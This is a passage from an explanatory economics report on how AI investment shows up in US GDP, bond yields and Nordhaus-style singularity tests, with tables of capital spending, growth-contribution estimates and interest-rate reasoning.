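| Data-center building and new power facilities | Investment in structures |
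| Servers and networking equipment | Investment in equipment |
| Software | Investment in intellectual property |
| Computing time to train a new AI model | Investment in intellectual property (research and development) |
| A household's AI subscription | Consumer spending |
| A foreign firm's use of an American data center | Exports |
| An American firm's use of AI in its own work | None, because it is a cost of producing something else |

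Servers are the largest cost of an AI data center. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's AI chips, together with the building, power and cooling it needs, costs about $4.5 million, and the rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that.

Most servers are imported, and GDP counts only domestic production. If a company buys $100 of servers, of which $60 is imported, BEA adds $100 to investment and subtracts $60 for imports, so GDP rises by $40. Economists sometimes call this subtraction a "drag" from imports, but it only offsets the foreign-made goods included in investment. It does not mean that importing the servers reduced American output.

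Domestic and imported value are not always so easy to separate. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make them, and workers in countries such as Mexico assemble many of the servers. If $25 of the $60 pays for Nvidia's design work, that amount should count as an export of services, and GDP should rise by $65. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that some of this income may not be recorded in the statistics.

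Timing can also mislead anyone who looks at a single quarter. If the $60 of imported goods arrives in September and sits in a warehouse, BEA adds $60 to inventories and subtracts $60 for imports. When the company installs the servers in October, equipment investment rises by $100 and inventories fall by $60. GDP is correct in both quarters, but an analyst who compared only equipment investment with imports would conclude that AI had subtracted $60 from GDP in the third quarter and added $100 in the fourth.

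### High spending and growing spending

Growth is the change in output, so spending that stays high but flat adds nothing to growth. Suppose an economy that produces $10 trillion a year starts buying servers that are all made domestically and last more than four years.

| Year | Spending on servers | Contribution to GDP growth | Servers in use, at original cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | | $0 |
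| 1 | $100 billion | +1.0 points | $100 billion |
| 2 | $100 billion | 0 | $200 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | 0 | $300 billion |
| 4 | $50 billion | −0.5 points | $350 billion |

The contribution to growth is largest in the first year, when the economy has the fewest servers, and negative in the fourth, although the economy then has more servers than ever. If the servers are useful, the output they help produce will appear elsewhere in GDP and can keep rising after the spending levels off.

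### What the companies spend

Five companies account for most of the investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five companies' capital spending from filings and forecasts. The forecasts for 2026 date from June or earlier.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 180 |
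| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Total as a share of US GDP | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Wachter and Wachter estimate that spending will total $1,090 billion in 2027, although no company has issued formal guidance for that year. The annual increases would then be $155 billion in 2025, $374 billion in 2026 and $335 billion in 2027. The companies would therefore add less to growth in 2027 than in 2026, even though their spending would rise by 44 percent.

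The shares of GDP in the last row overstate American investment because the company totals are global. Carpinelli and colleagues report that roughly half of the world's data-center capacity is in the United States. If half of the new spending is there too, the forecast for 2026 falls from 2.4 percent of GDP to about 1.2 percent. The totals also include Amazon's warehouses, as well as land purchases, which GDP excludes because land is not produced. Microsoft's figures through 2025 are for fiscal years ending in June, so the 2025 total omits its spending in the second half of that year.

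Other omissions make the totals too low. Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller data-center companies spent another $38 billion or so in 2025. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that the large companies also lease a growing share of their data centers. The cost of building the leased centers can appear in another company's accounts.

The official data suggest that the corrections matter. The five companies raised their spending by $155 billion in 2025, while U.S. private investment in computers, including ordinary office machines, rose by $92 billion.

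### How much AI has contributed to growth

Estimates of AI's share of US economic growth range from almost nothing to almost everything.

| Estimate | Period | Spending or output counted | Imports subtracted | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | No | 92% |
| St. Louis Fed | First nine months of 2025 | The same, plus research and data centers | Apparently not | 39% |
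| Carpinelli and colleagues, by spending | First nine months of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Yes | About 20% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by industry | First half of 2025 | Output of three technology industries | Not needed | About 40% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers, power | Yes | 35% |
| James Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Yes | 36% |
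| Menzie Chinn | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Yes, including all semiconductors | About 0% |

Furman, an economist at Harvard, got the highest figure because he did not subtract imports and because GDP grew slowly in the first half of 2025. It shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, averaging 1.6 percent. The Bank of Italy economists' data imply that his two categories contributed about 1.1 percentage points before subtracting imports, or two-thirds of growth. The investment bank Evercore ISI calculated 70 percent on the same basis. Furman's figure is higher, probably because he used earlier data.

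The two-thirds figure is now out of date. BEA has since revised growth in those quarters to 0.1 and 4.0 percent, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The same 1.1 points is about half of the new average.

Subtracting imports makes a larger difference. In the first three quarters of 2025, technology investment net of technology imports contributed about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues put this at around 20 percent of growth, though their rounded figures give 15 percent.

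The St. Louis Fed's 39 percent estimate, from *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), covers the same nine months and includes research and development and data-center construction as well as equipment and software. In the Bank of Italy data, equipment and software alone accounted for about 32 percent of growth before imports were subtracted, so 39 percent is about what one would expect from a broader count that also does not subtract imports.

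The estimate by industry adds up the growth in output of computer manufacturers, data processors and computer-services firms. Imports don't need to be subtracted, because an industry's value added excludes what it buys from others. This method includes the sale of AI services as well as the construction of data centers, but also everything else those industries do.

Soto and colleagues estimate AI's contribution to GDP growth for each quarter, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. In the first quarter of 2026, AI-related investment added about 1.18 percentage points, and net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45, leaving 0.73 points of the 2.1 percent growth. In the previous quarter, investment added 0.75 points and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving only 0.14. But GDP grew by just 0.2 percent in that quarter, on the revised figures, so AI's *share* of growth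 was 70 percent. Points are a much better measure than the share, which fell by half in the first quarter of 2026 even though the contribution in points rose fivefold.

These estimates also change. The economics blog Econbrowser reported an earlier version in *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*. In that version, AI contributed 0.63 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, which BEA still put at 1.6 percent at the time.

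*How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), by an economist at the bank ING, shows that AI's share of growth depends on how its contribution is defined. Information-processing equipment, software and data centers accounted for 50 percent of growth between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Counting only computers as equipment, which leaves out medical instruments and photocopiers, lowered the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net technology imports lowered it to 36 percent.

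Chinn, an economist who writes for Econbrowser, compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, parts and semiconductors. Their contributions to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 were about equal in size and opposite in sign, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). In August he had found that the two also roughly canceled in other recent quarters, except the second quarter of 2026 (Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*).

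AI investment may still add to GDP, because Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly American work. It also subtracts all imported semiconductors, including those used in cars, and it subtracts chips still in warehouses before they are counted as part of equipment investment.

Over periods of two quarters or more, the import-adjusted estimates of AI's contribution to growth, other than Chinn's, are about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year. That is large for one kind of investment in an economy that grows by about 2 percent a year, but tiny compared with Nordhaus's growth threshold of 20 percent.

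This accounting doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. If a data-center developer hires an electrician who would otherwise have wired a factory, AI's contribution rises and the factory's falls, but GDP is no higher. Baker reports that firms in parts of the country can't find construction workers, that investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025, and that real spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. Knightley found that business investment outside computers and software fell year over year for six straight quarters through early 2026.

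Rising stock prices, by contrast, can add to AI's effect on growth, because households whose shares have gained from enthusiasm about AI can spend more on restaurants and travel. No estimate in the table counts this spending as AI. Chinn cites research by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of the 2 percent growth in consumer spending in 2025 to rising wealth. That would add about two-thirds of a percentage point to GDP growth, perhaps more than AI investment itself. But AI did not produce all of the gain in wealth, and the extra spending could shrink if share prices fall.

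### The third quarter of 2026

The latest GDP figures look like the beginning of an acceleration. BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, then raised the estimate to 4.3 percent a month later. In the first estimate, investment rose by 37.4 percent in information-processing equipment, 9.6 percent in software and 7.5 percent in research and development (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Housing investment fell by 3.3 percent, its sixth decline in seven quarters.

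The table compares the two estimates. The revised figures for consumer spending and investment come from a Chinese news report, 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*.

| Growth at an annual rate | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in current dollars | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| GDP adjusted for inflation | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Business investment | 12.7% | 16.1% |
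| Business investment in equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |

Much of the upward revision to investment was in software, and it came mainly from new data on producer prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). When statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more real investment. Growth in equipment investment hardly changed, so the revision did not come from finding more servers. BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth by 0.6 points in current dollars and 0.9 points in real terms, so about a third of the revision to real growth reflects lower prices rather than more spending.

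This makes the revised figure less reliable than it looks, because software prices are hard to measure. BEA's separate estimate of gross domestic income grew by 4.4 percent, which seems to support the revised figure, but it doesn't test the software prices because BEA adjusts it for inflation with GDP's own price index.

Errors in the estimate for servers matter less. Lichtenberg reports that BEA built its first estimate of information-processing equipment mainly from import data. An error would therefore change investment and imports by about the same amount and largely cancel out in GDP.

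The revision also affects the productivity test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6 percent before BEA raised its GDP estimate. If the whole revision belongs to nonfarm business, which makes up about three quarters of GDP, and hours worked do not change, quarterly productivity growth would rise to about 4.8 percent. Growth over the year would rise from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent, still within the range of recent years.

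The quarter is weak evidence of an approaching singularity. US growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), and quarters above 4 percent are common. Growth over the latest four quarters averaged only about 2.2 percent because growth was so poor at the end of 2025.

AI investment also explains less of the 4.3 percent than the headlines suggest. Consumer spending contributed about 2.8 points. Inventory growth added 1.6 points in the first estimate, and some of those goods may be imported chips awaiting installation. Net trade subtracted more than 3 points in both estimates.

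Forecasters did not expect the pace to last. In late November, the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model estimated fourth-quarter growth at 2.9 percent, as Chinn (2026) noted in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*. Economists at Goldman Sachs had written a month earlier that the AI boom's largest boost to growth was already passing.

### The telecommunications boom of the 1990s

The United States had a similar investment boom in the late 1990s, when companies spent heavily on fiber-optic cable and other telecommunications equipment to carry internet traffic. Wachter and Wachter put the peak at about 1.5 percent of GDP and conclude that AI spending will pass it by a wide margin in 2026, but they compare global spending with American GDP. If only half of the $755 billion is in the United States, AI spending is still slightly below the telecommunications peak.

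Before subtracting imports, equipment and software together added about as much to growth in the first half of 2025 as they did during the dot-com boom, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

The 1990s boom left the economy more productive, but productivity growth fell back after 2004. Information technology had raised growth for about a decade without making it keep accelerating. Investment in it collapsed after 2000, years before the productivity gains ended, so spending was a poor guide to when the technology would raise productivity.

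Telecommunications companies laid far more fiber than they had traffic for, whereas data centers were running at close to full capacity when Carpinelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026. This makes a collapse for lack of demand less likely in the near term, although AI companies themselves are among the biggest users of that capacity.

Servers also don't last as long as fiber. Fiber laid in 1999 could still carry traffic 20 years later. If servers last five years, a company that stops buying them will have none left after five years. A collapse in AI spending would therefore leave much less behind than the telecommunications bust did, and maintaining today's capacity will require heavy spending every few years.

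### How long spending could keep doubling

The five companies raised their spending by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025, and their forecasts imply a 98 percent increase in 2026. If their spending then doubled every year, it would grow from $755 billion in 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in 2027, $3 trillion in 2028 and $6 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure would exceed all private fixed investment in the United States in 2026, including housing, factories and trucks, which Wachter and Wachter project at about $5.5 trillion. Counting only the American half of the companies' spending would delay this by one year.

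If AI data-center spending doubled every year, faster economic growth would not much slow its rise as a share of GDP. The table shows that share if GDP, in current dollars, grows by 5 or 20 percent a year. Private fixed investment is now about 17.5 percent of GDP.

| Year | GDP grows 5% a year | GDP grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 2028 | 8.7% | 6.7% |
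| 2029 | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| 2030 | 31.6% | 18.5% |

GDP growth at about Nordhaus's threshold would delay the point at which AI spending passes 17.5 percent of GDP by less than a year. GDP would have to double every year to hold the share at 2.4 percent. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before GDP accelerates that much. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 already implies spending growth of 44 percent instead of 98. At 44 percent, the companies' spending would reach $5.5 trillion in a little over five years.

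A slowdown would not by itself show that AI had failed. If chips become cheaper or algorithms more efficient, companies can keep adding computing power while spending the same amount. AI investment would then contribute nothing to GDP growth. In the fourth-year example above, the number of servers likewise kept rising while spending fell.

### Telling a boom in demand from a rise in capacity

If data centers are raising what the economy can produce, customers should be willing to pay for their services, and cloud companies' list prices suggest that they are. A rack that costs $4.5 million to deploy rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year and costs the owner only about $0.2 million a year to run. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude from these figures that a fully used data center pays for itself in about a year. They assume that most of its services go to final users, so they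 expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment did.

That assumption looks too optimistic. Bank data that Knightley cites suggest that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI, typically $20 to $30 a month. That is roughly $1 billion a year, compared with $381 billion of capital spending in 2025. Exports of computer services were at an annual rate of $82 billion in late 2025, but this was only about $8 billion more than a year earlier, and the total includes much besides AI.

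Most of the remaining demand must come from businesses, including AI companies themselves. A laboratory that rents servers to train a model may record the cost as research, which BEA counts as investment. GDP then includes the servers when their owner buys them and their services when the laboratory uses them to make a new model, even if no customer outside the AI industry buys anything. This resembles the feedback in Nordhaus's model. But because BEA values research at cost, GDP would rise by the same amount if the new model were useless.

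Revenue from customers outside the industry would therefore be better evidence than total cloud revenue, but companies rarely report it separately. Continued growth in this revenue would be especially informative after the supply of computing power had caught up with demand and rental prices had fallen, because today's high prices partly reflect a shortage.

Productivity by industry is a second check. Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity appears to be growing faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, than in the other two, but the trends in all three have been fairly steady. A boom in demand could raise productivity in any busy industry, but if AI is adding capacity, the gap between the most and least exposed industries should widen, most of all at firms that buy AI rather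 than sell it.

Aggregate productivity is a less useful test while the boom lasts, because high demand can raise it temporarily. Fernald's adjusted TFP figures suggest this may already be happening.

The clearest evidence may come when AI investment stops growing. For example, it might level off at 2 percent of GDP after adding half a point to growth each year. If the boom only raised demand, growth should then fall by about half a point, and by more if share prices also drop. If the data centers have raised capacity, output per hour in the industries that use them should keep rising faster than it did before the boom, even though investment no longer adds to growth.

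## What interest rates and investment plans imply about expected growth

Building a data center adds to GDP immediately, and the decision to build it also reveals what the company's managers expect to earn later. Long-term interest rates similarly reflect what savers expect. Nordhaus's tests use past output and income, so they can detect an acceleration only after it has begun. Interest rates and investment plans could change years earlier if people expect the acceleration.

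### Expected growth and the real interest rate

The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. It depends on expected growth because an extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. In the simplest case, its value is inversely proportional to consumption. If people expect to consume 2 percent more next year, a dollar then is worth about 2 percent less to them than a dollar now. If impatience takes off another 1 percent, they will lend only at a real rate of about 3 percent. In general,

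r = ρ + γg

ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With γ at 1, as in the example, the formula gives a real rate of 21 percent at Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent growth.

In the simulated economy described earlier, the return on capital also rises, from 5 percent at the start to about 84 percent when capital's share reaches 80 percent. This return is capital's share divided by the capital-output ratio, minus 5 percent for wear. A test based on Nordhaus's 2017 remark that real rates fall to zero would therefore have the wrong sign. That idea comes from Keynes, whose scenario requires an elasticity of substitution below one.

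Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use real interest rates to forecast transformative AI. They consider two outcomes, AI that raises world growth above 30 percent a year and AI that causes human extinction. Expecting either should raise real rates, because people who expect to be rich or to die have little reason to save. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction adds about 1 percentage point to the real rate. In the January 2023 blog post that led to the paper, they observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

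Part of the evidence linking real interest rates to growth comes from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real yields preceded faster GDP growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Real rates constructed for 89 countries from professional forecasts of inflation gave similar results. The bond record is short, though. American data begin in 1999, so a 20-year comparison that ends in 2022 has only four starting years, and the periods overlap almost completely. No country in these data grew at close to 20 percent a year for decades, so the relation might not hold at such rates.

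Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth consists largely of new products, for example, people may want to save for treatments or services that nobody can buy yet. People who expect to lose their jobs to machines also have a reason to save, even if they expect the economy to boom.

### What a bond yield can rule out

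Chow and colleagues' argument is strongest against the view that an explosion is nearly certain. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the formula above gives a 30-year bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, a yield of 3 percent and a price of about $41. If growth instead jumps to 20 percent after 20 years, the average yield is 9 percent and the price is about $7. Investors unsure which will happen pay a weighted average of the two prices, which differs from the price implied by averaging the yields.

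| Chance of a takeoff in 20 years | Price of the bond | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $37 | 3.3% |
| 50% | $24 | 4.8% |
| 90% | $10 | 7.6% |
| 100% | $7 | 9.0% |

A 10 percent chance of a singularity adds only 0.3 points to the interest rate, because the bond is valuable mainly in futures where no takeoff happens. A change that small is easy to miss among the other things that move rates.

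In May 2026, 30-year Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, yielded about 2.7 percent, according to the figure Wachter and Wachter use. The yield would be far higher if investors were confident of explosive growth within 20 years. If it would have been 2 percent had nobody thought a takeoff possible, the other 0.7 points are consistent with a 23 percent chance of the takeoff in the table. If it would have been 2.7 percent anyway, the implied chance is zero. Nobody can observe that baseline, which also includes any extra return investors require for tying up money for so long.

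### Bond yields around AI model releases

Economists can avoid the baseline problem by studying changes in yields when news about AI arrives. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied Treasury yields around the dates when leading laboratories released new models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. They should have risen if the new models had made people expect faster growth.

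A July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* extends the sample to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. To test whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. Few draws produced declines as large as the real ones for bonds of five years or more. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result is statistically significant in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not 30. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so the longer windows overlap heavily.

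Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier, which suggests that the bond market was responding to AI progress and not merely to the timing of the releases.

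In a model where everyone shares the economy's gains, the average release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would total almost 1.5 points, about three quarters of normal growth. Investors are unlikely to have become that pessimistic while share prices of AI companies rose sharply.

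Yields could also fall on good news about growth because of who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In the model, the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Others expect little of the new wealth and may lose their wages, so they want safe savings. AI could also enrich people who already save most of their income, and their extra saving would push rates down.

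Another explanation is that faster growth makes US government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig start from official budget rules of thumb. If annual productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion on benefits and other mandatory programs. Faster growth should likewise raise revenue by much more than it raises this spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and lower nominal yields (those not adjusted for inflation) by about 0.7 percentage points.

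That effect is surprisingly large, and it depends on Congress not spending the windfall or cutting taxes. The calculation is also less exact than it looks, since the fall in yields for the same scenario is given as 1.01 points in a later passage. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default did not clearly change around releases, though one would expect it to fall if the debt had become safer.

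Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall when a laboratory releases a model it keeps under its own control, but rise when it releases one that anyone can download. Any explanation should also account for this difference. It would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely.

### Why real rates have risen since 2020

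Long-term real rates rose in the early 2020s after falling for decades, and AI is a popular explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested this explanation in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", using data through September 2025. They estimated the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, when temporary disturbances should have passed. This rate had risen about one percentage point from its low in 2020 or 2021.

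This rate fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the three-day periods around 26 AI releases, depending on the estimate. Changes over the same periods around 52 pieces of federal budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise in the rate, and changes around all scheduled meetings of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee accounted for none of it.

The timing is another reason to doubt that AI caused the rise. Most of it came between 2021 and 2023, and few investors were thinking about generative AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. But three-day windows can miss gradual changes in beliefs, for example as companies announce larger data centers or customers find uses for the models. The study suggests that AI is a poor explanation for the rise but doesn't rule it out, and it leaves most of the rise unexplained.

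Federal Reserve officials disagree even about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Governor Michael Barr raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because he expects higher productivity to increase investment and reduce saving. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI will lower costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates for some time. His argument concerns how the Fed can respond while supply grows faster than demand, and does not explain why savers who expect to be much richer would keep lending at low rates for 30 years.

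### From spending plans to a productivity jump

Companies' spending plans seem to imply much more growth than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter assume that firms invest only if they expect to earn back the cost. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else, and calculate how much more productive the AI sector must have become to justify the planned spending.

In the model, AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year, and investors require a real return of 15 percent. A dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year to cover both. Firms keep adding equipment until the last dollar's worth earns that amount. If they want 2.7 times as much equipment with the same 40-cent requirement, the sector's productivity must have risen 2.7-fold.

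The factor of 2.7 comes from the five large technology companies' spending. In 2022 they invested $155 billion, enough to maintain a capital stock of $620 billion if 25% of it depreciates each year. Their actual and planned spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter treat the expansion as if it all happened in the first year. Of the total, about $155 billion replaces old equipment that year, $1,047 billion expands the stock, and $1,250 billion maintains the larger stock for three more years. The stock ends up at about $1,670 billion, or 2.7 times its original size.

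This shortcut understates the increase because most of the spending comes late and has little time to lose value. Adding each year's spending and subtracting 25 percent for depreciation gives a stock of about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the original.

In the model, the AI sector began at about 3 percent of output, so a 2.7-fold increase adds about 5 percent to GDP. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

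| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26 percent. Only the first row comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chance because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. The last row, which they call a singularity, is 58 percent over seven years, or less than 7 percent a year, well below Nordhaus's threshold.

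Even the first row, which adds an average of 0.8 points a year to growth, is optimistic by the standards of other forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the automation of cognitive work, and its modest scenario adds less than half a point by 2030.

### Testing the premises

The calculation measures what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. In the 1990s, telecommunications companies also expected to earn back the cost of their fiber. Wachter and Wachter accept this, and say a failed boom would lead to falling investment and possibly bankruptcies.

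Competition could produce too much investment even if every manager is well informed. Suppose customers will need $1 trillion of data centers, and five companies each build $400 billion worth, hoping to win 40 percent of the market. Together they build $2 trillion. An economist who assumed all $2 trillion would earn the required return would overestimate future demand by a factor of two. Companies may also invest to protect profits they already have, such as those from search advertising, without expecting to add much to total output.

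Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as though it invested only for itself. The implied productivity jumps range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This shows that the result doesn't depend on any single company, but it doesn't answer the objection. If all five companies were planning to win the same customers, each plan would still look profitable on its own, even though the plans couldn't all succeed.

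Comparing global spending with American output can overstate the extra GDP. If only half of the equipment is in the United States, as the capacity data cited earlier suggest, the same 2.7-fold jump applies to a sector half as large. The extra GDP then falls from 5, 20 and 58 percent to about 3, 10 and 29 percent.

Not all of the $155 billion spent in 2022 was for AI, but the estimated effect on GDP depends little on the share that was. If half was for other purposes, and that half stayed constant, the implied productivity jump rises to 4.4. But the jump applies to a smaller sector, so the effect on GDP is still about 5 percent.

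The result is much more sensitive to capital's share of the AI sector's income, which Wachter and Wachter set at one third. If a dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents, and that is a third of the income it generates, it must produce $1.20 of output. A company that rents out servers pays few workers, so capital's share is probably far higher. At 90 percent, each dollar of equipment must produce only 44 cents of output, and the initial expansion adds about 2 percent to GDP. Customers might gain more than they pay, but the decision to invest is not evidence that they do.

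### Why the safe rate barely rises

Wachter and Wachter's most useful result for reading bond yields is that the safe real rate for the years after 2030 rises only from 3.63 to 4.16 percent, even when AI accounts for the whole economy. This result assumes moderate risk aversion (a value of 3 on the usual scale) and a 4 percent chance each year of another jump, which they infer from stock prices.

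In that calculation, a jump nearly doubles consumption, so a 4 percent yearly chance of one adds about 3.7 points to average growth. If the extra growth arrived steadily, the safe rate would also rise by about 3.7 points. But no jump occurs in 96 years out of 100, and an extra dollar is worth only about a seventh as much to people after a jump as it is in those years. The prospect of a jump therefore hardly reduces their demand for safe bonds.

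Making the jumps larger doesn't restore the link between growth and interest rates. If each jump multiplied consumption by 2.7, average growth would rise by almost 7 points, but the same formula would raise the safe rate by only 0.36 points. The yield on a Treasury bond could rise by even less. Wachter and Wachter estimate that faster growth would make the government's debt easier to repay, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of an increase in the safe rate.

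A low real rate is weak evidence against high expected growth if people expect that growth to come in rare, unpredictable jumps, but it is still good evidence against widespread confidence in a takeoff on a known date. The strength of this conclusion depends on how much people dislike risk, which economists still disagree about. With risk aversion of 1 instead of 3, the safe rate rises by almost 2 points.

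The 4 percent chance is also uncertain. Wachter and Wachter derive it from the S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1 percent. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. But these are dividends per share, which also grow when companies buy back stock. A company that retires 2 percent of its shares each year can raise its dividend per share by about 2 percent a year without increasing its total payout. High share prices may also mean investors accept lower returns, in which case they need not expect a boom.

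## Scoring the tests together

Nordhaus's tests give conflicting results, so economists need a way to combine them to reach an overall conclusion. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus used a simple table that lists the result of each of his six tests and, for the positive ones, a rough time until economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

| Test | Result | Time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous | |
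| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative | |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive | 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Accelerating rise in the capital-output ratio | Negative | |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Mismeasurement hiding rapid growth | Negative | |

Nordhaus called the two positive results weak. He concluded that the singularity is not near, because most of the signs are missing and the two present would take about a century to reach the level at which growth takes off in his simulation.

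### Counting and weighing

The count depends on which tests are on the list. Nordhaus's 2015 list had capital prices and wages in place of substitution and mismeasurement. It also gave four negative results and two positive ones, and the same two tests were positive. Robin Hanson pointed out on Overcoming Bias that this count left out the best estimates of σ, which were below one and also contradicted the model.

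Some of the tests also overlap. A commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grouped the six results from 2015 into two pieces of evidence: productivity is not accelerating, and the trends in capital and information technology are compatible with a singularity only if it is a century or more away. Based on economic arguments of this kind, the commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably less than 50 percent. The post's author thought Nordhaus would put it below 10 percent. Nordhaus gave no probability, and his table doesn't imply one.

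To get a probability, an economist has to judge how likely each result would be with and without an approaching singularity. Suppose capital's share is 95 percent likely to rise on Nordhaus's path but 50 percent likely to rise without a singularity, because market power and accounting changes can raise it too. A rising share then multiplies the odds of a singularity by 1.9. Suppose also that productivity is 20 percent likely to show no acceleration on Nordhaus's path and 80 percent likely to show none otherwise. Seeing no acceleration then divides the odds by four. Together, the two results roughly halve the odds, so an economist who started with a 10 percent probability of a singularity would end at about 5 percent.

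An economist who expects firms to automate tasks one after another would learn much less from the same results, because in that model each result is about as likely with an approaching singularity as without one. After seeing the whole scorecard, this economist would still put the probability of an approaching singularity close to 10 percent.

### The Transformation Tracker

The Transformation Tracker appears to be the only rerun of Nordhaus's tests on data from the 2020s, and it covers only the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched it on June 10 as part of a set of AI indicators and first called it the Takeoff Tracker. The team includes Philip Trammell, who wrote the review of growth theory with Korinek.

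The lab looks for a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster. Its main example is an economy in which labor no longer limits output and growth comes from machines that multiply and improve themselves.

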